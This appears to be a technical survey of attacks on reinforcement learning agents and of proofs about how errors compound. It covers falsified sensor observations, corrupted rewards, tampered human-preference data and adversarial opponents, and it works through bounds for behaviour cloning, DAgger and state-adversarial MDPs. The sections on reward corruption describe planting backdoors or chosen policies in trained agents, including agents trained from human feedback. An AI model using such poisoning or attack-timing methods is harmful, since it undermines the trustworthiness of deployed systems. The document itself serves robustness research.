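# Attacks on reinforcement learning agents: falsified observations, corrupted rewards, adversarial opponents, and how errors accumulate over time

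## Reinforcement learning agents and the places an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a number that measures how well the action turned out, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Developers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 at or above professional level, to control robots and to plan routes for self-driving cars. It is also a standard stage in training large language models.

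Reinforcement learning agents are vulnerable to deliberate interference. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, trace the research to early 2017, when they and then Huang and colleagues showed that slight changes to the screen images of a video game could make a trained agent choose the wrong moves. Researchers playing the attacker have since falsified what agents observe, corrupted the rewards they learn from, and trained opponents to exploit the agents. In all these cases, each action changes what the agent encounters next, so a single mistake can spoil much of what follows. How much damage builds up depends on the task, the agent and what the attacker can interfere with.

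### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each step the environment is in some state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. For a self-driving car, the state includes the position and speed of nearby vehicles and the colour of the traffic lights. The agent receives an observation of that state through its sensors and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, the agent receives a reward, and the loop repeats. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that earns a positive reward for getting closer to its destination and a negative one for hitting the guardrail.

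The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the agent also observes the full state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the MDP as a special case of the partially observable MDP, in which the agent may see only part of the state, like someone in a maze who sees only the corridor ahead.

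A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. One run of the task is an episode, the number of steps in it is the horizon H, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Researchers often weight later rewards less using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Discounting can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the interaction ends. The expected length is then about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99, so a result stated with a discount factor has an implicit horizon.

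### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that come after it. In words, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In symbols:

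V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The inner sum, over next states s′, is Q(s, a). The outer sum averages it over the actions that the policy might take.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork, and γ = 0.9. One action takes it onto a narrow bridge and earns nothing. From the bridge, a step straight ahead reaches the goal and earns 10, while a step sideways drops the robot in the river, gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. The other action takes the robot by road, and it reaches the goal on its fourth step instead of its second. If the robot always walks straight, the bridge has a value of 10. Taking the bridge from the fork is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is better than taking the road, worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

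Suppose an attacker interferes with the robot's sensors on the bridge, so that it steps sideways one time in five. The value of the bridge falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and choosing it at the fork is worth only 5.4. The road is now the better choice, even though the attacker changed nothing at the fork. A robot that learned its values before the attack still estimates the bridge at 9, so it takes the bridge.

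### How developers train deep agents

One can solve the Bellman equation directly when there are only a few states. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, as Demontis and colleagues note, and driving has effectively infinitely many. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses neural networks to approximate the policy or the values. Its methods fall into two main families, with many hybrids.

In Q-learning, the network estimates Q(s, a) and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If an attacker falsifies the reward in one state, the error therefore spreads to the targets for the states before it. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues trained to play Atari games from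 screen pixels, adds a replay memory that stores past steps and supplies random batches of them for training. An entry that an attacker falsifies in this memory can be used in many batches.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly instead of deriving actions from estimated values. They make actions more probable when higher returns follow them. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates V(s), the return expected from a state, so that each action's result can be compared with that estimate. The best-known of these algorithms is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses each batch of experience for several updates while keeping the new policy close to the old one. Policies trained this way often remain partly random after training. Behzadan and Munir point out that this makes attacks harder to detect, since one odd action may be due to chance.

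In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi this way, without learning from human games, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. But self-play also creates an opening for attackers, because an agent that has only played opponents like itself may have little experience of the positions a very different player would produce.

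When developers can't write down the reward, as with "give a helpful answer", they can have the agent learn from human preferences instead. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent then trains on the model's scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes reward learning as decoupled from policy learning. Someone who tampers with the comparisons can therefore corrupt the reward without access to the agent.

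### The threat model

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Demontis and colleagues use these three categories. For reinforcement learning, it helps to divide the attacker's capabilities into the channel attacked, the phase in which the attack happens and the budget. Together with the attacker's goals and knowledge, these make five axes.

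The channel is the part of the loop that the attacker interferes with. It may be the observation on its way to the agent, the action on its way to the motors, the reward, or the dynamics, meaning the rules by which one state follows another. An attacker can also act in the environment as another participant, which can require very little access. In the threat model of *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker controls only its own agents and cannot alter the environment or the victim. Those agents need not take part in the victim's task.

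An attacker can interfere during training or after deployment, and some channels are open in only one of these phases. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) leaves reward changes out of its treatment of robustness after deployment because an agent needs the reward function only during training. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would still be exposed to them.

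Access describes what the attacker knows about the victim. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's weights. With gray-box access, the attacker can send inputs to the network and read its outputs but cannot see the weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the agent's behaviour. Some papers use these terms differently. Demontis and colleagues, for example, use "gray-box" for any partial knowledge and "black-box" for none. They regard the white-box setting as often unrealistic but useful as a worst case. An attacker with less access can sometimes train a substitute agent, develop an attack against it, and transfer that attack to the real target.

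The budget limits how much the attacker may change. For observations, it is usually a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed at one step. Under the L∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε, so one pixel can change a lot if the others hardly change. Behzadan and Munir also limit how often the attacker may alter a frame, such as once in every N frames. For corrupted rewards, the budget is measured by the attack cost, which is the total size of the changes over the whole of training.

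Attackers have different goals. Many want to minimise the agent's return. Others want to steer the agent into a chosen state, such as a collision with a guardrail, or make it learn a chosen policy. That policy can include a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Demontis and colleagues imagine a car that drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks that minimise the return from attacks that push the agent's actions as far as possible from its normal ones. The second kind is easier to compute because it doesn't require predicting the future, but it can waste effort changing actions that don't affect the outcome.

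The main attacks usually occupy these positions:

| | Falsified observations | Corrupted rewards | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Observation | Reward, or the human judgements behind it | Another participant's legal actions |
| Phase | Mostly deployment | Training | Deployment |
| Access | White-box in many tests, sometimes less | Varies; often knowledge of the task or the learning algorithm | Often only repeated play against a fixed victim |
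| Budget | ε per step, sometimes a cap on the number of steps | Total change to the rewards | The rules of the game, and time to train |
| Usual goal | Low return or a chosen state | A chosen policy or a backdoor | The victim's defeat |

The scheme also covers attacks on actions and dynamics. In the driving examples of Schott and colleagues, an action attack adds a small error to the steering angle after the car has chosen it, and a dynamics attack changes how surrounding vehicles behave as the car changes lanes. Researchers often use such attacks to prepare agents for the physical world, where masses and friction never quite match the simulator.

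### What "state perturbation" usually means

Many papers on falsified observations use the term "state perturbations", though the attacker usually changes only what the agent observes, not the true state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that navigates by GPS. The car is in state s, but a false reading puts it in a nearby state, ν(s), and the policy picks an action that would suit ν(s). The next state still depends on the car's true state, s, so the car may hit a wall. The attacker must choose each false reading from a set B(s), typically the readings close to the true one. This is the basis of the paper's state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP.

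The SA-MDP differs from a partially observable MDP, which covers ordinary sensor noise, because the attacker picks the worst reading that B(s) allows instead of following fixed probabilities. It also differs from a two-player game, in which both sides see the true state and the opponent's moves change it.

Schott and colleagues, however, use "current state perturbation" for an attack that alters the world itself, by shifting nearby vehicles just before the car changes lanes. A false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's action, whereas a change to the true state can affect everything after it even if the agent's action stays the same.

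### Why an agent is harder to judge than a classifier

Most methods for falsifying observations come from earlier work on image classifiers, where the attacker looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier give a different label. The classifier labels each image independently, so if an attacker causes errors on 10 images out of 1,000, the other 990 labels are unaffected. Counting errors is not enough to score an agent, because its actions affect which states it reaches next. If it takes a wrong action at 10 steps out of 1,000, the other 990 steps may happen in states it would never have reached without those mistakes. The loss can then grow faster than the number of mistakes, which is called compounding error.

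Behzadan and Munir describe two further differences. A classifier's output can be checked against a label immediately, but a chess program may receive no reward until the game ends, so it is harder to say which move caused a bad result. A shift in the training data is a warning sign of tampering for a classifier, but an agent's training data shifts anyway as it explores.

The harm a perturbation does also depends on where the agent is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. In open ground, where many neighbouring states lead to similar futures, the agent can recover even if an attacker removes nearly all the information in its observation. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible, even for an agent with unlimited training against it. A robust agent should learn to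 take another route if one is nearly as good. If there is no such route, the only attacks worth training against are those weak enough to leave some way across.

A single wrong action can lower the delivery robot's return a little or a lot. The return falls from 9 to 8.1 if the robot wastes one step at the fork before taking the bridge, but to −9 if it steps sideways on the bridge.

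## Proofs about how errors accumulate over time

Many of the proofs about how an agent's mistakes add up come from imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert instead of collecting rewards. These proofs involve no attacker, and the agent errs because it has seen too few examples or fitted them imperfectly. But a wrong action leads to the same next state whether imperfect learning or an attacker caused it, so the proofs also help show what an attacker can gain by causing wrong actions.

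### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. A developer records the states an expert visited and the actions the expert took, then trains a network to predict the action from the state, much as one trains an image classifier. All the examples come from states that a competent expert reached. A network trained on recordings of a careful driver has few examples of a car halfway off the road, so its predictions are unreliable once its own mistake puts the car there.

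Suppose each correct step earns 1, so that the expert's return is H. The learner chooses a wrong action with probability p at each step until its first mistake, after which it is lost and earns nothing more. For the first mistake to come at step t, the learner must get t − 1 steps right and then err, which has probability p(1 − p)^(t−1). It then loses step t and every later step, or H − t + 1 steps in all. The expected loss is therefore

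L = Σₜ p(1 − p)^(t−1) (H − t + 1), summed from t = 1 to H

While pH is small, the factor (1 − p)^(t−1) stays close to 1, and the sum is roughly p(H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or about pH²/2. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake spoils. With p = 0.01, the figures are:

| Horizon H | Loss if each mistake costs only its own step (pH) | Loss if the first mistake costs the rest of the episode | Approximation pH²/2 |
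|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 5,000 |

Lengthening the episode from 10 steps to 100 makes the loss about 70 times larger. The approximation fails at 1,000 steps because the learner can't lose more than the whole episode.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to explain an earlier theorem. Ross and Bagnell (2010) had proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from behaviour cloning grows at most quadratically with the horizon H. The expected loss is at most pH² if p is the learner's average error rate in the states the expert visits and no step can add more than 1 to the loss.

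This is twice the figure derived above because p is now an average over steps, and the errors may cluster early. In the worst case they all fall on the first step, where the error rate is pH. Each error there affects all H steps, so the loss is pH². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example that reaches this limit.

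In an example by Kääriäinen (2006), a learner predicts a sequence, using its own previous output for each prediction. His formula matches a chain in which each output should copy the previous one but, with probability p, switches from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With p = 0.01, a sequence of 100 outputs contains about 29 wrong ones on average. The average would be about 37 if every output after the first switch stayed wrong, but a second switch undoes the first.

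### The cost of a single wrong action

In most tasks, a mistake costs more than its own step but less than the rest of the episode. The performance difference lemma, which Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, credits to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives an exact account of these costs. It uses the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the agent does by taking action a once and then returning to its usual policy. For a reference policy π′ and another policy π, the lemma is

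V_π(s₀) − V_π′(s₀) = Σₕ E[A_π′(sₕ, aₕ)]

where the states and actions on the right come from running π. The reference π′ could be an expert or an agent that nobody is attacking, and π the imperfect learner or the same agent under attack.

The lemma follows from letting π control the first h steps of an episode and π′ control the rest, then raising h from 0 to H one step at a time. Each increase gives π control of one more action and changes the expected return by the advantage of that action. At h = H, π has replaced π′ entirely, so these changes add up to the difference in expected return between the two policies.

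With discounting, the advantage at step h (counting from zero) is multiplied by γʰ. In the delivery robot example, a step straight ahead on the bridge is worth 10 and a step sideways is worth −10, so stepping sideways has an advantage of −20. The robot reaches the bridge after one step, so this advantage is multiplied by γ = 0.9. The result is −18, which matches the earlier drop in the robot's return from 9 to −9.

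The lemma evaluates the actions in the states that π reaches, not those that π′ would have reached. A low error rate in the expert's states is therefore by itself weak evidence of a small loss, because the learner may act much worse in the states its mistakes lead to.

Small errors in value estimates can also lead to much larger losses in performance. Kakade and Langford recall a bound on this loss for an agent that chooses actions using estimates of a policy's values. If every estimate is within e of the true value, the agent's new policy can be worse than the old one by at most 2γe/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 198e. Corrupted rewards can cause such small errors in many states at once.

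### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with behaviour cloning on the expert's recordings. The learner then acts in the environment, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats. A driving agent that keeps drifting off the road would collect examples of how to steer back.

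The guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. By the performance difference lemma, a learner with error rate p in the states it reaches itself loses at most upH more than the expert over H steps. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, DAgger finds a policy that satisfies this bound plus a constant that doesn't grow with H. Here p depends on how well the available policies can imitate the expert in the states visited during training.

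If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to H. But u can be as large as H when one mistake spoils every later step, and the bound is then pH² again. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game, where the expert was a human, and at Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

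### A worst case that no learner can avoid

Ross and Bagnell's bound left open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor of H². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that their example did not settle this, because behaviour cloning solves it perfectly after a single demonstration. They proved that for any learner, there is some task in which it loses at least a constant times the smaller of H and |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate when the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, so no algorithm can do substantially better across all tasks.

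The proof constructs a task with one bad state that the learner can never leave and where it earns nothing. In every other state, the expert's action earns a reward and moves the learner to a new state drawn at random, while any other action sends it to the bad state. One of the states in the random draw is common, and the others each come up with probability 1/(N + 1). A given rare state is therefore missing from all N demonstrations at a given step about 37% of the time. At each step, the learner has a chance proportional to |S|/N of landing in a state for which it has no example and must guess. Using this chance as p in the first-mistake calculation gives a loss proportional to |S|H²/N.

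The result assumes a finite set of states, rewards of up to 1 at every step, and a learner that doesn't know how actions lead to new states. The expert's action in one state need not indicate what to do in another, so the learner can't generalise. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that typical tasks behave this way.

The bound still holds if the learner can query the expert during the task, as in DAgger. A learner that departs from the expert's action falls into the bad state, where it can learn nothing useful about the other states, so it can do no better than follow the expert throughout. That gives it the same information as a recorded demonstration. This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because u is roughly equal to H in this task.

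Rajaraman and colleagues showed that knowing the transition probabilities lets a learner reduce the loss to |S|H^(3/2)/N. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) then showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 3/2 in general. They explain the gain with the example of a car that has gone off the road. To get back, the driver must know how the car responds to its controls, even if no demonstration includes that situation.

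### Small errors in unstable systems

The analysis so far has treated each action as either right or wrong. But a robot's motor commands are continuous and nearly always slightly wrong, so how errors accumulate depends on whether the system shrinks or enlarges small deviations.

Let x be a robot's distance from its intended path, and suppose that x′ = ax + d, where x′ is the distance at the next step, d is a fresh error at each step and a is the factor by which the system multiplies the existing deviation. Starting on the path with d = 0.01, the deviations are:

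| | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With a = 0.9, old errors fade and the deviation levels off at d/(1 − a) = 0.1. With a = 1, the errors simply add up. If the cost of each step equals the deviation, the total cost then grows with the square of the horizon, although here the agent never gets lost. With a = 1.1, the earliest errors dominate. After 50 steps, the first error of 0.01 contributes about 1.07 to the deviation, compared with 0.01 from the latest error.

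Errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* by constructing tasks in which deviations shrink exponentially both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. A learner can imitate the expert closely on the expert's own states, but its error when it acts for itself is larger by a factor proportional to 1.05^H (about 131 at H = 100), until the error reaches a ceiling.

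Their proof relies on the learner not knowing which of two systems it is controlling. In their simplified version, the system is either x′ = ρx + u or x′ = −ρx + u, where u is now the learner's action and ρ is greater than 1. If ρ = 1.1 and the learner uses a fixed rule u = kx, choosing k = −1.1 cancels the deviation in the first system but multiplies it by −2.2 in the second. Choosing k = 0 multiplies it by 1.1 in the first and −1.1 in the second. No value of k makes deviations shrink in both systems.

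In this simplified version, both systems are unstable if left alone. The full proof uses two-dimensional systems that are stable if left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not match the expert's behaviour in the demonstrations. To match the demonstrations, the learner must adopt a rule that destabilises one of the two systems, and it can't tell from them which system is the real one.

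This lower bound assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics and can't practise in the environment or question the expert. It also assumes that the demonstrations leave some directions unexplored. The learner's policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness must be the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction no longer works if any one of these restrictions on the policy is dropped. In the simplified example, a learner with memory could work out the sign after one step from how x responded.

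A second theorem removes the restrictions on the policy but allows systems that are unstable without control. For every method that learns only from demonstrations, there is then some task on which its error grows like 2^H, up to a ceiling. The theorem requires the number of state dimensions to grow at least as fast as log H.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the system behind the first theorem. As training went on, standard behaviour cloning became more accurate on held-out expert data but worse at controlling the system. Random actions did better than all the learned policies because the system settles down by itself. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth in error.

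All of this is consistent with the bound of pH², where p is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert. With continuous actions, the learner almost never matches the expert exactly, so p is close to 1 and the bound is too large to be informative. Rounding the actions to a finite set makes exact matches possible but adds its own error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a lower bound that includes a term proportional to H times the rounding error, and more demonstrations can't remove that term.

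### When errors do not compound

The expected loss in the first-mistake calculation is much smaller if the agent can recover. If a lost agent has a 1 in 10 chance of getting back on course at each step, the expected loss for p = 0.01 and H = 100 falls from 37 to about 8. With a 1 in 2 chance, it falls to about 2. With recovery, the loss is roughly the number of mistakes times the average time the agent spends lost after each one, so it grows in proportion to the horizon.

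For continuous control, the corresponding condition is a stable closed loop, meaning that deviations shrink when the learned policy is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most the learner's total error on the expert's states times a constant that doesn't depend on H. This constant contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the rate at which deviations shrink, and the factor is 10 for a = 0.9 in the example above. The learned policy itself must stabilise the system, even if the expert already does. This is easier to achieve when developers know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

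In 2024 Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning can have a loss that doesn't depend on the horizon, even if the task offers no way to recover. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem. The learner must train with the log loss, which means choosing the policy that gives the highest probability to all the recorded actions together. The expert's policy must belong to the set Π of |Π| candidate policies. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward for an episode is at most R, behaviour cloning's loss is at most about R log|Π|/N.

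This is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. In their task, each step can earn 1, so R = H. The learner may need a different action for each state at each step, so with |A| possible actions there are |A|^(|S|H) candidate policies, and log|Π| = |S|H log|A|. R log|Π|/N is therefore |S|H² log|A|/N. The factor of H² disappears if the total reward is fixed, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and the same network chooses the action at every step, so that the set of candid,ate policies doesn't grow with H.

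The result is also compatible with the first-mistake calculation, which holds p fixed as the horizon grows. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed. A longer demonstration contains more examples, and if the same rule applies at every step, these extra examples reduce p. An attacker can undo this benefit, because more demonstrations may reduce the agent's own mistakes without reducing those the attacker forces on it.

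Sriraman and colleagues show how much the theorem depends on clean demonstrations. In their model, a random action replaces the expert's intended one with probability η at each step, and the learner tries to match what the expert would have achieved without this noise. Learning from recordings alone then requires a number of demonstrations that grows like (1 − η)^(−H). The chance that a demonstration contains no noise is (1 − η)^H, so with η = 0.05 and H = 100 steps, only about 1 demonstration in 170 is noise-free.

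If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about states the learner reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only with H². Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models doing modular addition and school-level mathematics. Learning from the expert's feedback on the learner's own attempts clearly beat behaviour cloning when the expert was noisy, and did about as well when it was not.

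### Random errors and an attacker's choices

The calculations above mostly treat mistakes as random, but an attacker can choose when they happen. In the first-mistake example, an agent with a 1% error rate loses 37 steps out of 100 on average. If an attacker forces a mistake at step 1, the agent loses all 100, even though the attacker interfered at only 1% of the steps.

The gap is wider in tasks where most mistakes are harmless. Suppose that a mistake at the first of 100 steps loses the whole episode, but a mistake at any later step loses only that step. Random errors at a rate of 1% then lose about 2 steps on average, because they seldom hit the first step. An attacker who knows that the first step is critical can still make the agent lose all 100 by causing one mistake. In the performance difference lemma, random errors incur something like the average loss over wrong actions, whereas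 an attacker looks for the largest. Testing an agent with random noise can therefore make it look much safer than it is, and researchers have built attacks that target critical steps.

An attacker can also make errors reinforce each other. In the example of x′ = ax + d, if each push of 0.01 is equally likely to go either way, many pushes cancel out. The standard deviation after 50 steps is then about 0.02 for a = 0.9, 0.07 for a = 1 and 2.6 for a = 1.1. An attacker who always pushes the same way produces deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 11.6. In the copying example, random flips make about 29 of 100 outputs wrong because later flips undo earlier ones. An attacker who flips the first output and then prevents any further flips makes all 100 wrong.

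These examples assume the attacker can force any mistake. Real attackers are often more limited. For falsified observations, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss in terms of how far the permitted false readings can shift the policy's action probabilities. DAgger's guarantee, however, covers only the states that the learner reaches by its own actions, and an attacker may push it into other states.

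Recoverability and stability still help against an attacker, provided they hold in every state the attacker can cause. If each wrong action reduces total reward by at most u when the agent acts normally afterwards, then by the performance difference lemma an attacker who forces k mistakes causes a loss of at most ku, no matter when the mistakes occur. For k = 3 and u = 5, the loss is at most 15 steps' worth of reward, whether the episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. In the stable system with a = 0.9, an attacker who pushes the robot by 0.01 in the same direction at every step never moves it more than 0.1 from its path.

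## Proofs about agents whose observations are falsified

Someone who tampers with a sensor chooses what the agent sees but can't force it to make whatever mistake they want at any moment, so the damage depends on how the agent responds to false observations. Most proofs about such attacks use the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues.

### The SA-MDP and related models

In an SA-MDP, the attacker picks an observation ν(s) from the allowed set B(s), while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state s, as in the example of the car with a false GPS reading. The agent therefore takes action a with probability π(a | ν(s)). If B(s) contains only s for every state s, the attacker cannot falsify any observation and the model reduces to an ordinary MDP.

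In an older model, the robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the environment may follow the worst transition probabilities from an allowed set. This suits a robot whose mass or friction is uncertain. The best policy is easier to find because the agent always knows its state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes one such model in which a single policy is optimal from every state. The policy depends only on the current state and how many times the adversary has departed from the usual transitions. SA-MDPs don't generally have such a policy.

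*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) covers a case between the SA-MDP and the partially observable MDP. In a partially observable MDP, sensor errors have fixed probabilities. Here the errors are still random, but their probabilities can take their worst values within limits. In one example, a robot measures the texture of sand before deciding whether it can use a corridor. A wrong reading hurts the robot at one point in its plan and helps it at another, so the worst case is milder if the error rate has to be the same at both points.

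### The attacker's best plan

When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP of its own. The states are the same, the attacker's "action" is the observation it shows, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Ordinary MDPs have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the attacker needs neither randomness nor memory. The agent's value under the best attack, Ṽ(s), satisfies

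Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

This equation differs from the usual Bellman equation in two ways. The agent's action probabilities come from the false observation ŝ, while the transitions and rewards still come from s, and the attacker picks the ŝ that makes the total smallest. Because the total includes γṼ(s′), the best attacker considers later rewards as well as the immediate one. It may pass up a small reduction in the agent's reward now if that leads to a state where a false observation would reduce the reward much more.

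In a small task, one can compute Ṽ by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In a large task, the attacker can learn its policy by reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients for this, because it can treat the victim as part of the environment.

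### An example with three states

Finding the best policy for the agent is harder. Zhang and colleagues show why with an example that has three states arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next one. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

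Without an attacker, the best policy is to leave state 1 and then stay put, which earns 1 at every step and is worth 100. The attacker can reduce this to zero by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so that it stays, and state 1 when the agent is anywhere else, so that it moves on. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step earns 0.5 per step on average, whatever it sees. These are the values under the best attack for several memoryless policies, meaning policies that use only the current observation:

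| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.95 | 59.3 | 70.3 | 65.3 |

Of the eight deterministic policies, six stay on some observations and move on others, so the attacker can trigger whichever action earns nothing. The other two, "always stay" and "always move on", each earn less than the fair coin from at least one of the three states. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one, but here randomness protects the agent from the attacker.

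No memoryless policy is best from every state either. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must always stay, whatever it observes, because the attacker could show it anything. But then it earns nothing from state 1. The last two rows show the same conflict on a smaller scale, where raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.95 increases what the agent earns from state 2 but reduces what it earns from state 1.

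### How much a small change in the agent's actions can cost

Even when no best policy exists, one can bound how much a given policy loses. Zhang and colleagues do this using the total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an agent goes straight with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 after a true observation, but 0.8 and 0.2 after a false one, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest such distance over all states and all the false observations allowed there. Then the loss from any state is at most αD:

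V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

Here V(s) is the value without an attacker, and R_max is the largest absolute reward.

An agent under attack acts exactly like an unattacked agent with the policy π′(a | s) = π(a | ν(s)), so the proof can apply a general bound by Achiam and colleagues (2017) on the difference in expected return between two policies. Acting differently in the states it would have visited anyway lowers the agent's expected return by up to 2R_max D. Those actions also take it to different states, which lowers the return by up to a further 2γR_max D/(1 − γ)². This second term has two factors of 1/(1 − γ), one for the number of steps at which the attacker can divert the agent and one for the number of later steps that each diversion affects.

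The first part appears to lack a factor of 1/(1 − γ), since that loss can recur at every step. Adding it makes α equal to 2R_max/(1 − γ)². The performance difference lemma gives the same constant. Shifting a probability of D between actions lowers the expected value at a step by at most D times the gap between the best and worst action values, which is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). Summing over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps gives 2R_max D/(1 − γ)².

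With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the published α is 19,802 and the corrected one is 20,000. No value can exceed 100 in such a task, so the bound is trivial once D reaches about 0.005. The bound is loose partly because it uses R_max, which allows for rewards as low as −1. If rewards can't be negative, the gap between action values is at most 100, and the lemma bounds the loss by 10,000D.

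In the worst tasks, the loss is about that large. In the earlier first-mistake example, an agent earns 1 per step until it errs and nothing afterwards. An attacker who makes it err with probability 0.001 at each step reduces its value from 100 to 90.9. The loss is 9.1, compared with bounds of 10 from the lemma and 19.8 from the published formula. The square of the effective horizon appears here for the same reason that H² appears in imitation learning.

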